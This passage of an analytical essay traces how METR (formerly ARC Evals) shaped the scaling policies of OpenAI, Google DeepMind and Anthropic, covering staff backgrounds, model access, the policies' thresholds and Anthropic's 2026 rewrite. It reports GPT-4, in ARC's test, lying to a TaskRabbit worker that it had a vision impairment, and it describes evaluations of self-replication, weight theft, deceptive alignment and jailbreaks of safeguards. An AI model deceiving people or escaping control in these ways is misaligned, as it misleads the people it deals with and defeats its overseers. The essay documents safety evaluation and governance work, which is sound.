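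Barnes thought that labs should not use such clauses at all and should protect employees who report safety concerns, even when a report includes confidential information. She also liked an idea that Christiano had published in 2018, in which a company marks certain public statements and lets its employees anonymously attach public caveats or contradictions. She considered a promise to pause development at a given capability an excellent candidate for this treatment. Outsiders could then check scaling policies without depending on an evaluator's good relations with the company.

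Painter's position was simpler. Barnes was "very confident" that he had never been under any such obligation to OpenAI.

### Counting METR's staff

In a 2026 argument on LessWrong, one participant complained that most of the AI safety community's resources had gone into evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, and into conditional promises like scaling policies. Barnes replied that METR had not used up much experienced technical talent. She wrote that only around two or three of its current employees had held full-time technical AI safety roles before joining. She later edited the comment and admitted that her original wording had been an overstatement.

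A commenter disagreed, saying they recognised about half the names on METR's staff list as people who had been around the AI safety scene for four to eight years. They named 14 people, including Barnes, who replied about each one in turn, starting with herself.

Much of the disagreement arose because Barnes and the commenter were counting different things. The commenter included anyone long involved in the community who would probably have worked on a related project if METR had not existed. Ajeya Cotra had worked on AI at Open Philanthropy, the field's largest early funder, since at least 2018. Kit Harris had spent seven years at Longview Philanthropy, where he led grant investigations in AI and biosecurity. Sydney Von Arx had co-founded a fellowship that Open Philanthropy funded. Barnes left out Harris and Von Arx because their work was not technical, but she accepted that it was reasonable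 to count Cotra's grantmaking.

Other people on the list had technical interests but had never held a full-time safety job, as far as Barnes knew. Wijk had held summer fellowships in 2019 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older AI safety nonprofit, and at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. METR hired him partway through a PhD in theoretical computer science. Megan Kinniment had been a research fellow at the Oxford institute, and Michael Chen had interned at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. Nikola Jurkovic came straight from his undergraduate degree at Harvard, where he had worked on AI safety projects.

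Barnes had counted Lawrence Chan, who studied for his PhD at the Berkeley centre and then worked at Redwood and ARC. She had also counted Daniel Filan, though she did not consider him a typical case. Filan studied at the same centre, and both Barnes and Christiano had appeared on his podcast. She was unsure about Thomas Kwa. His short biography lists a team at MIRI and then several empirical alignment projects, which suggests that he belongs in the count if the work was full-time. Barnes added that the clearest example was David Rein, whom the commenter had missed.

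The total therefore depends on the rule:

| What counts | Who meets it | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Long involvement in the AI safety community | Everyone the commenter named | 14 |
| A full-time technical safety job, clear cases only | Chan, Rein | 2 |
| The same, including cases Barnes called less typical | Chan, Rein, Filan, Barnes | 4 |
| The same, including grantmaking and the case she was unsure about | Chan, Rein, Filan, Barnes, Cotra, Kwa | 6 |
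| Paid work at a frontier lab | Barnes, Painter | 2 |

Barnes's "two or three" is accurate under the narrowest rule and somewhat low under the looser ones. The commenter accepted that her original claim was an overstatement but did not think technical experience was so much more valuable than other kinds. Barnes replied that she didn't either. She had assumed people worried mainly about technical staff because most of METR's jobs were technical.

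They were arguing about whether METR had taken people away from other useful work. The last row of the table is the most relevant to the separate question of whether its staff linked it to the labs. Judging by the careers described in the discussion, only Barnes and Painter, of the 14 people, had worked at a frontier lab, Painter part-time. The other 12 had come from the same community as many of the labs' safety researchers but had not worked at a lab.

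Similar ideas could therefore plausibly come from a shared background rather than from job moves. Two people who learned about AI risk together at Redwood or at the Center for Human-Compatible AI might later join METR and Anthropic respectively. Both could favour scaling policies because of what they had read and discussed years earlier. They might also still be friends and talk about work.

### The researchers Anthropic hired directly

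Barnes compared METR's share of experienced researchers with Anthropic's to show how small it was. She listed 30 people at Anthropic with several years of experience in technical AI safety. By her account, 21 had worked on safety teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or both, and nine had worked full-time on safety at universities or nonprofits. The first group included Jan Leike, Chris Olah, Jared Kaplan and Amanda Askell. The second included Evan Hubinger, Sam Bowman and Ethan Perez.

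She wrote the list from memory and expected to be wrong about roughly two of the names. She thought there were probably as many again who were less typical or whom she was unsure about. She was also defending METR against the charge that it used up talent, so a long list suited her argument. Still, two or three errors would barely change the comparison, in which Anthropic had 21 people from rival labs and METR had two.

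Anthropic is a much larger organisation, so the comparison is weak evidence of which of the two was more inclined to hire from labs. The absolute numbers matter more. If researchers carried ideas about safety from OpenAI to Anthropic, most of them could do so by changing jobs, without working at an evaluator in between.

Far fewer than 21 could have influenced Anthropic's first scaling policy, which the company published in September 2023. Leike did not join until May 2024. Olah and Kaplan were among the people who left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021, before ARC Evals existed. The founders decided to leave together, so counting each one separately would exaggerate how often researchers moved between the companies. Barnes gave no dates for the others and did not say which of them, if any, had worked on the policy.

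Another participant in the discussion suggested that scaling policies and similar commitments had also drawn many people to Anthropic or OpenAI to work on them, and that these people were unlikely to leave even though the policies had not worked out. If so, some of the labs' policy staff joined because the policies already existed or were coming, and their presence cannot explain why the companies adopted them.

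Barnes's list also cannot show how many people left METR for a lab, because METR is itself a nonprofit and the list could include a former employee among the nine people from universities and nonprofits without mentioning METR. One of the nine, Tao Lin, co-authored ARC Evals' 2023 report on whether language-model agents could carry out autonomous tasks. His case suggests that some people moved from the evaluator to a lab before 2026, but it is weak evidence of how many.

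METR and the labs wanted the same people. In a fundraising appeal, Barnes explained that companies' arguments for the safety of their models were becoming more complex, and that METR needed staff who could follow them. That meant hiring people who might otherwise work at a frontier lab, at a time when the labs' pay was rising rapidly. She said a shortage of donations was then limiting recruitment somewhat.

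By August 2026 Barnes no longer considered money the main obstacle to METR's growth. METR had only 35 staff and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report. Barnes said METR could raise the funds to grow many times over but could not find enough qualified people. Many people with the right experience already worked at the labs, and some began moving to METR during 2026.

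## OpenAI and Google DeepMind: model access, joint papers and scaling policies

OpenAI published a scaling policy in December 2023 and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024, both within eight months of ARC Evals' public description of such policies. Each document acknowledges ARC Evals or METR. Personal ties may explain the similarity, since Barnes had worked at both companies and Christiano at OpenAI. However, OpenAI did not say who wrote its policy, and several of the people behind Google DeepMind's had already worked out much of the idea in a joint paper a year earlier.

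### How ARC Evals came to test GPT-4

Barnes told Filan in 2024 that OpenAI had approached ARC Evals first, through its general red-teaming programme, in which outside experts look for dangerous behaviour before a model's release. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), other experts in the programme put questions about unconventional weapons to both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines, and found that GPT-4 sometimes saved several hours of research. They could not get it to design new biochemical substances.

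Neither Barnes nor OpenAI attributes the invitation to a personal tie. Such a tie may still have helped, since few people then knew how to test a model for dangerous abilities, and Barnes had tested OpenAI's code models while working there. OpenAI also thanked Jacob Hilton, who moved from the company to ARC, for input on drafts of its GPT-4 report. His help is evidence of contact between the two organisations, but not of favouritism towards ARC.

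ARC Evals tested several early versions of GPT-4. It could not fine-tune them (train them further on examples of a task), and it never had the version OpenAI released. OpenAI acknowledged, in a passage METR later quoted, that the released version could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. ARC would need to test that version, with its own fine-tuning, before anyone could reliably judge the risk.

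The staff tried to make up for this by hand. In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, a 2023 interview, Barnes said they would give the model a task, such as using a credit card to set up a server running a copy of itself, and watch where it failed. If slightly different tools might have let it succeed, they supplied those tools and tried again. GPT-4 had no good way to browse the web, so a person acted as its browser and made the clicks it specified. Sometimes a person chose the best of several actions the model proposed, or corrected facts it had made up, to find out whether a fixable mistake or a deeper failure of reasoning had stopped it.

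In the best-known test, GPT-4 could not solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block bots, so it turned to a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs. The worker asked whether it was a robot, and GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment. GPT-4 did worse at phishing. It could list the steps of a campaign, but it started sending the emails before building the fake website they linked to.

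Human help of this kind gave the test a margin of safety by supplying abilities the model lacked, but it could only approximate what fine-tuning would have revealed. Existing personal ties may have helped ARC Evals gain access, but they did not secure the level of access that a proper evaluation needed.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dated 18 December 2023, lists no authors, so outsiders can't tell whether former colleagues of Barnes or Christiano wrote any of it. OpenAI made its Preparedness team responsible for maintaining the framework. Aleksander Mądry, a computer scientist from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the team and had told a US Senate forum on 6 December that it was driving OpenAI's work on catastrophic risk (*Statement of Aleksander Mądry*, 2023).

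OpenAI credited ARC Evals briefly, recognising other organisations for publishing "Responsible Scaling Policies" and linking those words to ARC Evals' September post. In the same part of the introduction, it presented the framework as another way to meet the voluntary commitments it had made in July, which the White House had announced.

The framework covers four kinds of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI rates a model low, medium, high or critical in each, once without safeguards and once with them. The first rating determines how much security the model needs, and the second determines what the company may do with it.

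If OpenAI trains a model that rates high for persuasion, it must guard the model against theft, add safeguards, and withhold the model until its rating with those safeguards falls to medium. In OpenAI's own example of such a case, an outside auditor then confirms the result before release, "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found".

All five of ARC Evals' components are present in some form:

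| ARC Evals' component | OpenAI's version, December 2023 |
|---|---|
| Limits | With safeguards in place, no deployment above medium and no further development above high |
| Protections | Tighter security once a model rates high without safeguards; refusals and restricted access where needed |
| Evaluation | Tests before, during and after training, including on versions fine-tuned for misuse |
| Response | Deployment or development stops until safeguards lower the rating; a fast track for sudden risks; yearly safety drills |
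| Accountability | An internal advisory group, outside audits, and a board that can overrule executives |

The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* also described the framework as structurally similar to ARC Evals' outline, with new terminology.

OpenAI's framework matches ARC Evals' approach least closely on accountability, which for ARC Evals meant scrutiny by outsiders. OpenAI's executives can act without consulting the advisory group, and the group, the executives or the board decides when to hold an audit. Proposed changes to the framework go through the same people. OpenAI promised to keep records of its decisions, but only for its board and staff.

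Barnes instead criticized the security section. She told Filan that she remembered it as a promise to have good security, but she wanted OpenAI to promise to stop if its security was not good enough. The text supports her, since OpenAI wrote that it would strengthen its security by the time a model was rated high but did not say what would happen if the improvements were late. Its limits on deployment and development are much firmer.

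OpenAI's rules cover ARC Evals' speciality under model autonomy, which includes "autonomous replication, adaptation". A model rates critical if it can profitably survive and copy itself in the outside world with minimal instruction, steal its own weights despite the company's security, or do AI research entirely by itself. This bar is higher than the one ARC Evals was using in mid-2023, when Barnes set the threshold at whether a model could plausibly replicate if no human resisted. Under its rules, OpenAI could deploy a model rated medium for being able to rent a server and complete a freelance job, and could keep developing one that did substantial research on improving itself.

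OpenAI may have talked to Barnes's staff before publishing, since she said they had encouraged several labs to write such policies. She did not say whom they had dealt with at OpenAI. The link to ARC Evals' post is good evidence that OpenAI knew about the ARC Evals proposal, but the role of personal ties can only be guessed at.

### The paper that came before the policies

DeepMind's staff were developing similar ideas before ARC Evals published its proposal. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 2023) argued that developers should test general-purpose models for abilities that could cause enormous harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Ten of the 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind. Two worked at OpenAI, one at Anthropic, one at ARC, three at policy institutes and four at universities.

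Christiano was the only author from ARC, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was the only one from that company. Jade Leung and Daniel Kokotajlo were from OpenAI. The acknowledgements also list Barnes and her colleague Hjalmar Wijk for comments or discussions. That February, Leung had helped to organise a one-day workshop on dangerous-capability evaluations, and the paper drew on discussions there. Staff of all three frontier labs and ARC were therefore exchanging ideas on the subject at least seven months before any of the labs had a scaling policy.

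The authors were connected through the Centre for the Governance of AI, a policy institute, as well as through ARC. Allan Dafoe, the last-named author, had founded it before he joined DeepMind, and two of the others, Ben Garfinkel and Markus Anderljung, still worked at the centre. Dafoe later helped lead the work on DeepMind's scaling policy, so the centre is at least as plausible a route into the company as Barnes's earlier job there.

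The paper calls for dangerous-capability evaluations and for alignment evaluations, which test whether a model would be inclined to do harm. It lists nine dangerous capabilities, including cyberattacks, persuasion and self-proliferation, in which a model escapes its environment, earns money and runs more copies of itself. The paper's rule of thumb is that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues harmful goals of its own.

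Shevlane and colleagues then proposed ways to use the results:

- Before a large training run, the developer tests smaller models for early warnings. Sufficiently worrying results should delay the run, or pause one that has started.
- Before release, the developer assesses the risk again, and afterwards it keeps testing as users find new applications and as it updates the model.
- The developer reports results to outsiders, and lets independent researchers and auditors examine the model.
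- A model with dangerous abilities gets much stronger security, including protection against the model itself.

They also asked policymakers to require outside audits of the most capable systems. They were cautious about how much labs should tell one another, because a lab that learned it was falling behind might cut corners on safety. One option was for companies to report unexpected alignment problems promptly, but to report dangerous abilities only once a model passed a high threshold.

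The paper already contains most elements of a scaling policy, including tests, security, outside scrutiny and the possibility of a pause. It mainly lacks a limit fixed in advance. It recommends that companies write internal policies for responding to results, but does not specify which results would be bad enough to stop them. ARC Evals wrote four months later that each company should specify those results beforehand. This fits Barnes's recollection that the emphasis on such limits came mostly from her group.

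The paper credits ARC Evals with building tests of self-proliferation and running them on GPT-4 and Claude. Meanwhile, DeepMind was developing tests of manipulation in a project led by Mary Phuong. In one of its games, a model has to get an unsuspecting person to say a particular word during a conversation.

### DeepMind's tests and its Frontier Safety Framework

DeepMind applied these ideas to its Gemini models. The technical report *Gemini* (2023), in an edition that also covers the Gemini Advanced service launched in February 2024, cites the Shevlane paper for its definition of dangerous capabilities and describes four sets of tests:

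- In hacking exercises, the models could use a command line to look for hidden information. The stronger ones solved various entry-level challenges, but all struggled when a challenge needed longer exploration and planning.
- In conversations with human volunteers, they tried to persuade or deceive.
- For self-proliferation, agents attempted difficult tasks involved in gaining resources and improving themselves. They did not come close to succeeding on most of them.
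- For situational awareness, the models had a reason to notice and alter the computer systems around them. Without hints, they generally missed the chance.

DeepMind either borrowed its self-proliferation tasks from the 2023 report by Megan Kinniment and her colleagues at ARC Evals, which it cited, or modelled them on the tasks in that report. This is the most concrete sign of ARC Evals' technical influence on DeepMind. The influence did not depend on anyone changing jobs, because the report was public.

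Dragan, King and Dafoe announced Google DeepMind's scaling policy in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 May 2024. Semafor reported in *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* that DeepMind would discuss the policy the following week at an AI safety summit in Seoul.

Unlike OpenAI's document, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* names its developers, eight people working under seven leaders who included Dafoe, chief executive Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg. Eight of the ten DeepMind authors on the 2023 paper appear again as developers, leaders or contributors. Two of the framework's eight developers, Lewis Ho and Sebastian Farquhar, had co-written the paper, and three more were thanked in it. DeepMind's policy therefore came largely from people who had been working on the subject inside the company for at least a year.

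DeepMind was linked to METR through Legg, who had worked with both Christiano and Barnes, and it thanked METR for "contributing their expertise on Responsible Capability Scaling". Responsible Capability Scaling was the British government's name for the approach, and a footnote in the framework cites the government's guidance alongside ARC Evals' post and the policies of Anthropic and OpenAI. The acknowledgement is stronger evidence than a citation because it shows that METR helped directly, but it doesn't show how much of the text METR influenced or whether that influence came through Legg.

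The framework uses thresholds called critical capability levels (CCLs). To set one, DeepMind identifies the main ways a model could cause harm in a given field and the minimum abilities it would need to do so. It then designs easier tests that a model should pass before it reaches the CCL. If a model passes them, the company draws up a response plan that covers security for the weights and limits on how people can use the model.

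The first version had thresholds for autonomy, biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. The autonomy threshold is close to ARC Evals' idea of autonomous replication. A model reaches it if it can acquire resources by itself and use them to keep extra copies running on rented hardware. One of the biological thresholds concerns a model that gives amateurs knowledge only experts now have, which was also ARC Evals' leading example. But DeepMind treated all these abilities as things people might misuse. It left for a future version the danger of a system acting against humans on its own, which had been central to ARC Evals' work.

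The companies also chose different testing schedules. Both used effective compute, which adjusts the computing power used in training for improvements in data and algorithms. OpenAI would test at least every time effective compute more than doubled, while DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning. Over a hundredfold increase, OpenAI's rule would require about six rounds of tests (2^6 is 64), and DeepMind's compute rule only two (6^2 is 36). Either schedule would avoid multiplying training compute by 100 in one go, which Barnes had warned against in 2023.

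DeepMind's commitments were looser in other ways. If a model passed the warning tests before protections were ready, the company would pause deployment or development "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests. It had defined five security levels but not yet decided which one each threshold required. It was still exploring whom to alert outside the company and how to involve independent experts. Of ARC Evals' five components, the framework covered evaluation well, began to address limits, protections and responses, and offered little accountability.

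Some of the variation probably reflects differences between the companies. People who had left years earlier could bring both the same proposal, but the companies had different resources for carrying it out. Barnes told Filan that Google already had teams and isolated machines for handling protected Gmail data, so it could reach certain levels of security fairly easily. OpenAI had no such team. She thought the smaller labs might find it easier to study a model's dangerous abilities in depth.

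### Researchers who moved directly between labs

Some of the best-connected researchers, such as Jan Leike, never worked at ARC. Leike was one of Christiano's co-authors in 2017, and moved from DeepMind to OpenAI in 2021 and to Anthropic in May 2024. When OpenAI published its framework, he was co-leading its Superalignment team, one of the groups that the Preparedness team was supposed to consult about safeguards. Christiano's ideas could have reached the framework through him, though OpenAI did not credit him or anyone else.

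Geoffrey Irving's career fits the old-colleagues explanation better than anyone else's at DeepMind. He worked with Barnes and Christiano at OpenAI before moving to DeepMind, and later became chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body. Yet neither the 2023 paper nor the first version of DeepMind's framework lists him as an author, developer or helper. People with backgrounds in policy research and DeepMind's own safety work are prominent in both documents, though Irving may have influenced colleagues informally. Leung also joined the British institute, after leaving OpenAI, so this network extended into government.

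Barnes doubts that safety researchers change companies much by joining them. When Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, asked her in February 2025 about people who had joined labs hoping to change their colleagues' opinions, she said the record looked "pretty bad", with many people giving up on one lab and leaving. She made exceptions for those skilled at internal politics, those who put safety measures into practice, and those willing to expose serious wrongdoing. She headed an independent organisation that competed for the same staff, so she had some reason to take this view.

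She also thought that labs could more easily adopt research from outside than from a competitor. If the same is true of policies, it helps explain why a small nonprofit had influence with much larger companies. Anthropic had published the first scaling policy, but when OpenAI's framework mentioned such policies, it linked to ARC Evals' post instead of Anthropic's document. Five months later, however, DeepMind cited both of its competitors, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

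### What METR could and could not check

Shevlane and colleagues had cited ARC Evals' work among their references on outside audits, and many people came to think of METR as the labs' auditor. In 2024 METR published a correction: "We should not be considered to have 'audited' GPT-4 or Claude." It described that work as informal pilots or research collaborations. Confidentiality agreements covered all of it, METR had no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody had formally agreed that its findings would affect a decision to release a model. METR's first priority was to develop good tests that governments, companies or other evaluators could run.

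METR was nevertheless talking to companies about becoming a third-party evaluator, and people disagreed about what was holding this back. In the discussion of the correction, Barnes accepted that METR was short of capacity and could not promise thorough tests for every top lab at short notice. But she thought the labs' willingness to share access and information was the bigger constraint. Some useful arrangements would take little of METR's time, such as commenting on a draft scaling policy or placing an employee inside a company to observe its own tests. She thought it would be misleading to conclude that Anthropic would love more outside oversight but could find nobody to provide it.

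She repeated the argument to Wiblin, who had heard the opposite view from Nick Joseph of Anthropic. She said METR had turned down some requests because the work would have been laborious or given little real assurance. Labs tended to want a promise that METR would test every model, so that they could say it had. METR wanted the results to reach decision-makers, and it wanted permission to reveal when a company had rejected its advice. It also wanted to know about the most capable systems a company was using internally, because by the time a model is tested just before public release, the company has already built it and may have started using it.

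Barnes did not think secrecy justified the labs' reluctance, because telling three people at METR an anonymised version of something 1,000 employees already knew would add little risk. She attributed most of the difficulty to disorder at the smaller companies and to bureaucracy and lawyers at the larger ones.

She had an interest in blaming the companies, but she admitted that METR had so far been "vaguely showing up and asking nicely", and had not pushed hard because it lacked the staff to follow through. She also expected much better access before long. Her account is therefore more convincing as a description of both sides' limits than as proof that the labs were the main obstacle.

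It also suggests how little personal ties could achieve. Barnes had contacts at the labs, but she was still asking for basic access more than a year after this began. Former colleagues could get METR a hearing and a mention in a policy, which required very little of a company. Friendship helped less with getting access to unreleased models, which took staff time, legal approval and the attention of senior people.

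### The frameworks since 2025

OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025. It cut the four ratings to two, high and critical, and stopped tracking persuasion under the framework. It also moved autonomous replication from the main risks to a list of areas for further research. Version 2.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from February 2025, has separate parts for misuse and for deceptive alignment, where a system hides aims that its developers did not intend. This filled part of the gap DeepMind had acknowledged in 2024. A third version in September 2025 added a threshold for harmful manipulation.

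*Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of the critical levels in DeepMind's tests, although its best attempts at two AI research tasks beat the best solutions by human experts. Its ability to help with cyberattacks had risen enough for the company to start a response plan, with more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards. The tests covered weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and deceptive alignment, but no longer treated autonomy as a separate category. At both companies, then, the structure that ARC Evals promoted has lasted longer than the separate category for autonomy, the danger ARC Evals was set up to test for.

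## Holden Karnofsky and Anthropic's scaling policy

Holden Karnofsky advised ARC Evals while it was urging companies to adopt scaling policies, and in January 2025 he joined Anthropic to work on the company's own policy. He then led a rewrite, published in February 2026, that removed the policy's best-known promise, which was to stop scaling whenever Anthropic's protections fell behind its models.

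### From Open Philanthropy to Anthropic

Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which researches charities, and then Open Philanthropy, which he helped to run until July 2023. Open Philanthropy's *Holden Karnofsky is leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment* credits him with leading the organisation to focus much more on global catastrophic risks. Its annual grants grew from a few million dollars to many hundreds of millions under his leadership.

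In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI over three years (Open Philanthropy, 2017). OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied by proposing a partnership. Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee work on safety and governance. He planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to argue for alignment research, among other things.

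Open Philanthropy expected most of the grant's benefit to come from this relationship rather than from the money. It wanted to be close to one of the few organisations that might build transformative AI, to get to know top researchers, and to improve the career options of people who wanted to work on safety. It disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both then at OpenAI, were already its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

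Karnofsky stayed on OpenAI's board until 2021, longer than the grant's three years. His exact departure date is unclear. OpenAI (2021) announced Helen Toner as a new director on 8 September, and Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* reports that Karnofsky's name disappeared from the company's website between October and November. Loeber thinks Karnofsky picked Toner to take his seat, but infers this from their shared connection to Open Philanthropy. By then the Amodeis had left to found Anthropic, so for some months Karnofsky was a director of one lab while his wife helped lead a competitor.

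Karnofsky wrote in *We're Not Ready* (October 2023) that he had spent much of the previous few months helping to get scaling policies adopted. He opened the piece by disclosing that he was married to Anthropic's president and, through her, had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

Karnofsky mentioned the marriage again when he left Open Philanthropy. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2024), he explained that he no longer had much to do with grants, and that it was a significant problem if people thought he did, especially given his wife's position. He stayed on Open Philanthropy's board for the time being. The Carnegie Endowment, a research institute on international affairs, appealed to him partly because its network was well outside his own.

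About a year after Anthropic adopted its scaling policy, Karnofsky began spending a lot of time advising the company on it. Anthropic hired him in January 2025 without announcing it. Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported the hire the following month in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband*, and the company confirmed that he was working on the policy under Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer.

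### What Anthropic took from ARC Evals

Anthropic published its first scaling policy on 19 September 2023, a week before ARC Evals published its general description of such policies. Although Anthropic published first, both organisations say the influence ran mainly from ARC Evals to Anthropic. In its announcement, Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for its help, particularly with tests for autonomous abilities, and acknowledged that ARC Evals' broader framework had inspired its approach.

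Karnofsky gave a consistent account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), where he wrote that in 2023 he had worked with METR "to develop and pitch the basic idea". He did not name the people he pitched it to at Anthropic. He could probably get a hearing there through his marriage, but Anthropic was also one of ARC Evals' two partners at the time, so ARC Evals did not need him to reach the company.

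Barnes remembered some independent development at Anthropic, and the policy does sort models and protections into AI safety levels (ASLs), a structure that ARC Evals' text lacks. The levels were loosely modelled on the American biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Anthropic described its existing protections as ASL-2 and noted that they overlapped heavily with commitments it had recently made to the White House. The stricter ASL-3 protections would apply to a model that significantly raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of replicating by itself. Anthropic defined those signs as an overall success rate of 50% on a set of test tasks.

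This structure clearly includes ARC Evals' components. The 50% rule is a limit fixed in advance, and the ASL-3 measures are the matching protections. The response is Anthropic's commitment to pause scaling or delay new models whenever it could not comply with the safety procedures in time. Accountability rested largely on a designated officer and the board, and Anthropic expanded the role of outside experts a year later.

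The policy was unusually precise about evaluation. Anthropic would test its models at every fourfold increase in effective compute, and it tried to make the tests sensitive enough to give a warning at one-sixth of the level it considered dangerous. If a model narrowly avoided triggering one test, the next would catch it at about two-thirds of that level. This margin depended on the assumption that effective compute predicts dangerous abilities.

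Anthropic gave up much of this precision in October 2024. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company decided that the science of evaluation was too immature to support an exact buffer. It also extended its testing deadline from three months to six, because frequent testing had left too little time to develop better tests. Autonomous replication, ARC Evals' speciality, no longer automatically triggered stronger protections. A model that reached that threshold would instead get more tests while the company sped up its preparations. These changes came before Karnofsky joined the staff, but at around the time he began advising the company in earnest.

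### Three goals and a pause

Karnofsky recalls having three goals for scaling policies. He wanted a "forcing function" that would make companies work urgently on protections, because they would be embarrassed to miss a standard they had set in public. He wanted companies to try out practices that regulators could later require. He also hoped that developers and governments would come to agree on which abilities were dangerous and what to do about them.

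He says a substantial voluntary pause, without regulation behind it, was never a core goal. A few companies far ahead of the rest might conceivably slow down because of their policies, but the policies could succeed without this.

Karnofsky's writing from the time mostly supports him. In *We're Not Ready*, he put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10% and 90% if developers built sufficiently advanced AI soon, on roughly the path they were following. He said the world would pause immediately if it were up to him. But like ARC Evals, he thought people who disagreed about the danger could still agree on conditions for a pause. He expected such agreement to make good regulation easier to achieve, and wrote that scaling policies alone were not enough.

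People had reasons to expect more. When Karnofsky left for Carnegie, he described his framework as including "precommitments" to have protections ready in time, or to pause until they were. ARC Evals had made readiness to pause one of the framework's five components. So pausing was always part of the design, even if Karnofsky never counted on one company doing it alone. He accepts that Anthropic's policy was easy to read as such a promise, and that the company is responsible for that impression.

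### What the policy changed inside the company

Karnofsky thinks the scaling policy's clearest success is making Anthropic's models resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. He believes that without something like the policy, the company would not have made its models so hard to misuse for chemical and biological weapons.

The technical part of this was a set of classifiers, separate programs that screen for dangerous uses. Deploying them involved many departments. Engineers had to build them into the company's products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, decided who should get exemptions, and made sure partners selling access to Claude used the same safeguards. Many of these people had other priorities and their own opinions about what was dangerous. A public commitment gave them a common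 goal and gave Karnofsky and the responsible officer a reason to ask for their help.

He is unsure whether the result justified the effort, and readers of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* disputed how good it was. One reader, citing a jailbreak, guessed that anyone could jailbreak any model for a particular question in about ten hours. Someone involved in that jailbreak replied that it concerned a chemical weapon, which Anthropic's safeguards did not yet cover. A later attack on the biological safeguards took about 40 hours, and Anthropic fixed the weakness after the testers reported it.

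The effect on security was more mixed. Staff concentrated on protecting model weights, partly by limiting how quickly data could leave the company's systems. Karnofsky thinks this was a reasonable bet, but worries that it took attention away from many small, dull improvements that would have protected against more kinds of attack.

Staff also disagreed about whether the ASL-3 standard required stopping even a technically sophisticated employee with authorised access from stealing the weights. Anthropic revised the policy to exclude such insiders in May 2025, the same month it put its ASL-3 protections into effect. The company argued that people were more likely to misuse a model through a jailbreak than by stealing it, but the timing suggests that narrowing the standard also helped Anthropic meet it.

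### Why Karnofsky wanted a new policy

Karnofsky began pushing for a rewrite of the policy in February 2025, a month after he joined. His main concern was the next set of protections. People generally understood the old policy to require security against state-backed hackers once models could do much more to help with weapons programmes or speed up AI research. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach that level within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the security ready by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be the same.

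He says the target was so far away that it stopped motivating anyone. Staff could gamble on long shots, or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirement would not take effect soon. He compares this to a five-kilometre run, in which a runner trying for a personal best will finish faster than one trying to break the world record.

He also felt the policy distorted the company's judgement. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to slow down or stop, at great commercial cost. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that its models lacked the relevant abilities or that its protections were on track. He does not think the company made unreasonable calls.

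This is a serious admission about self-regulation. ARC Evals had wanted test results to determine when scaling should stop, but the people interpreting them worked for the company that would have to stop. Harsher penalties put more pressure on those people, so the strictest rule was the most likely to bias their assessment.

Karnofsky did not think a pause by Anthropic alone would achieve much. There may be a long period in which a company can no longer show that its models are safe but cannot convince others that they are dangerous. Anthropic adopted its ASL-3 protections because it could not make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after considerable work, including a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He argues that a company that stopped during such a period would probably look alarmist, and that some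 competitors would treat its absence as an opportunity.

In its explanation, Anthropic emphasises a collective action problem. It argues that if one company pauses development to improve its protections while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. Karnofsky's main reason is instead that the policy's design was flawed, and he says he does not see the race to build powerful AI as a coordination problem. He believes both explanations are honest, because people at the company had understood the original policy differently.

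### The 2026 version

The new policy took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates Anthropic's plans from the measures it thinks the whole industry would need.

| Part of the policy | Before the rewrite | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Stop when protections fall short, whatever competitors do | Delay in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Strictest protections | Requirements for Anthropic | Recommendations for the industry |
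| Planned improvements | Safeguards tied to dangerous abilities | Public goals on which Anthropic grades itself |
| Assessing risk | A case that a model is below a threshold or has adequate safeguards | Regular reports on overall risk, covering models in internal use too |

Anthropic's two remaining commitments to delay apply to what it calls highly capable models. If Anthropic has a clear lead, meaning that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If all the competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. In April the company added that it might also consider pausing in other circumstances.

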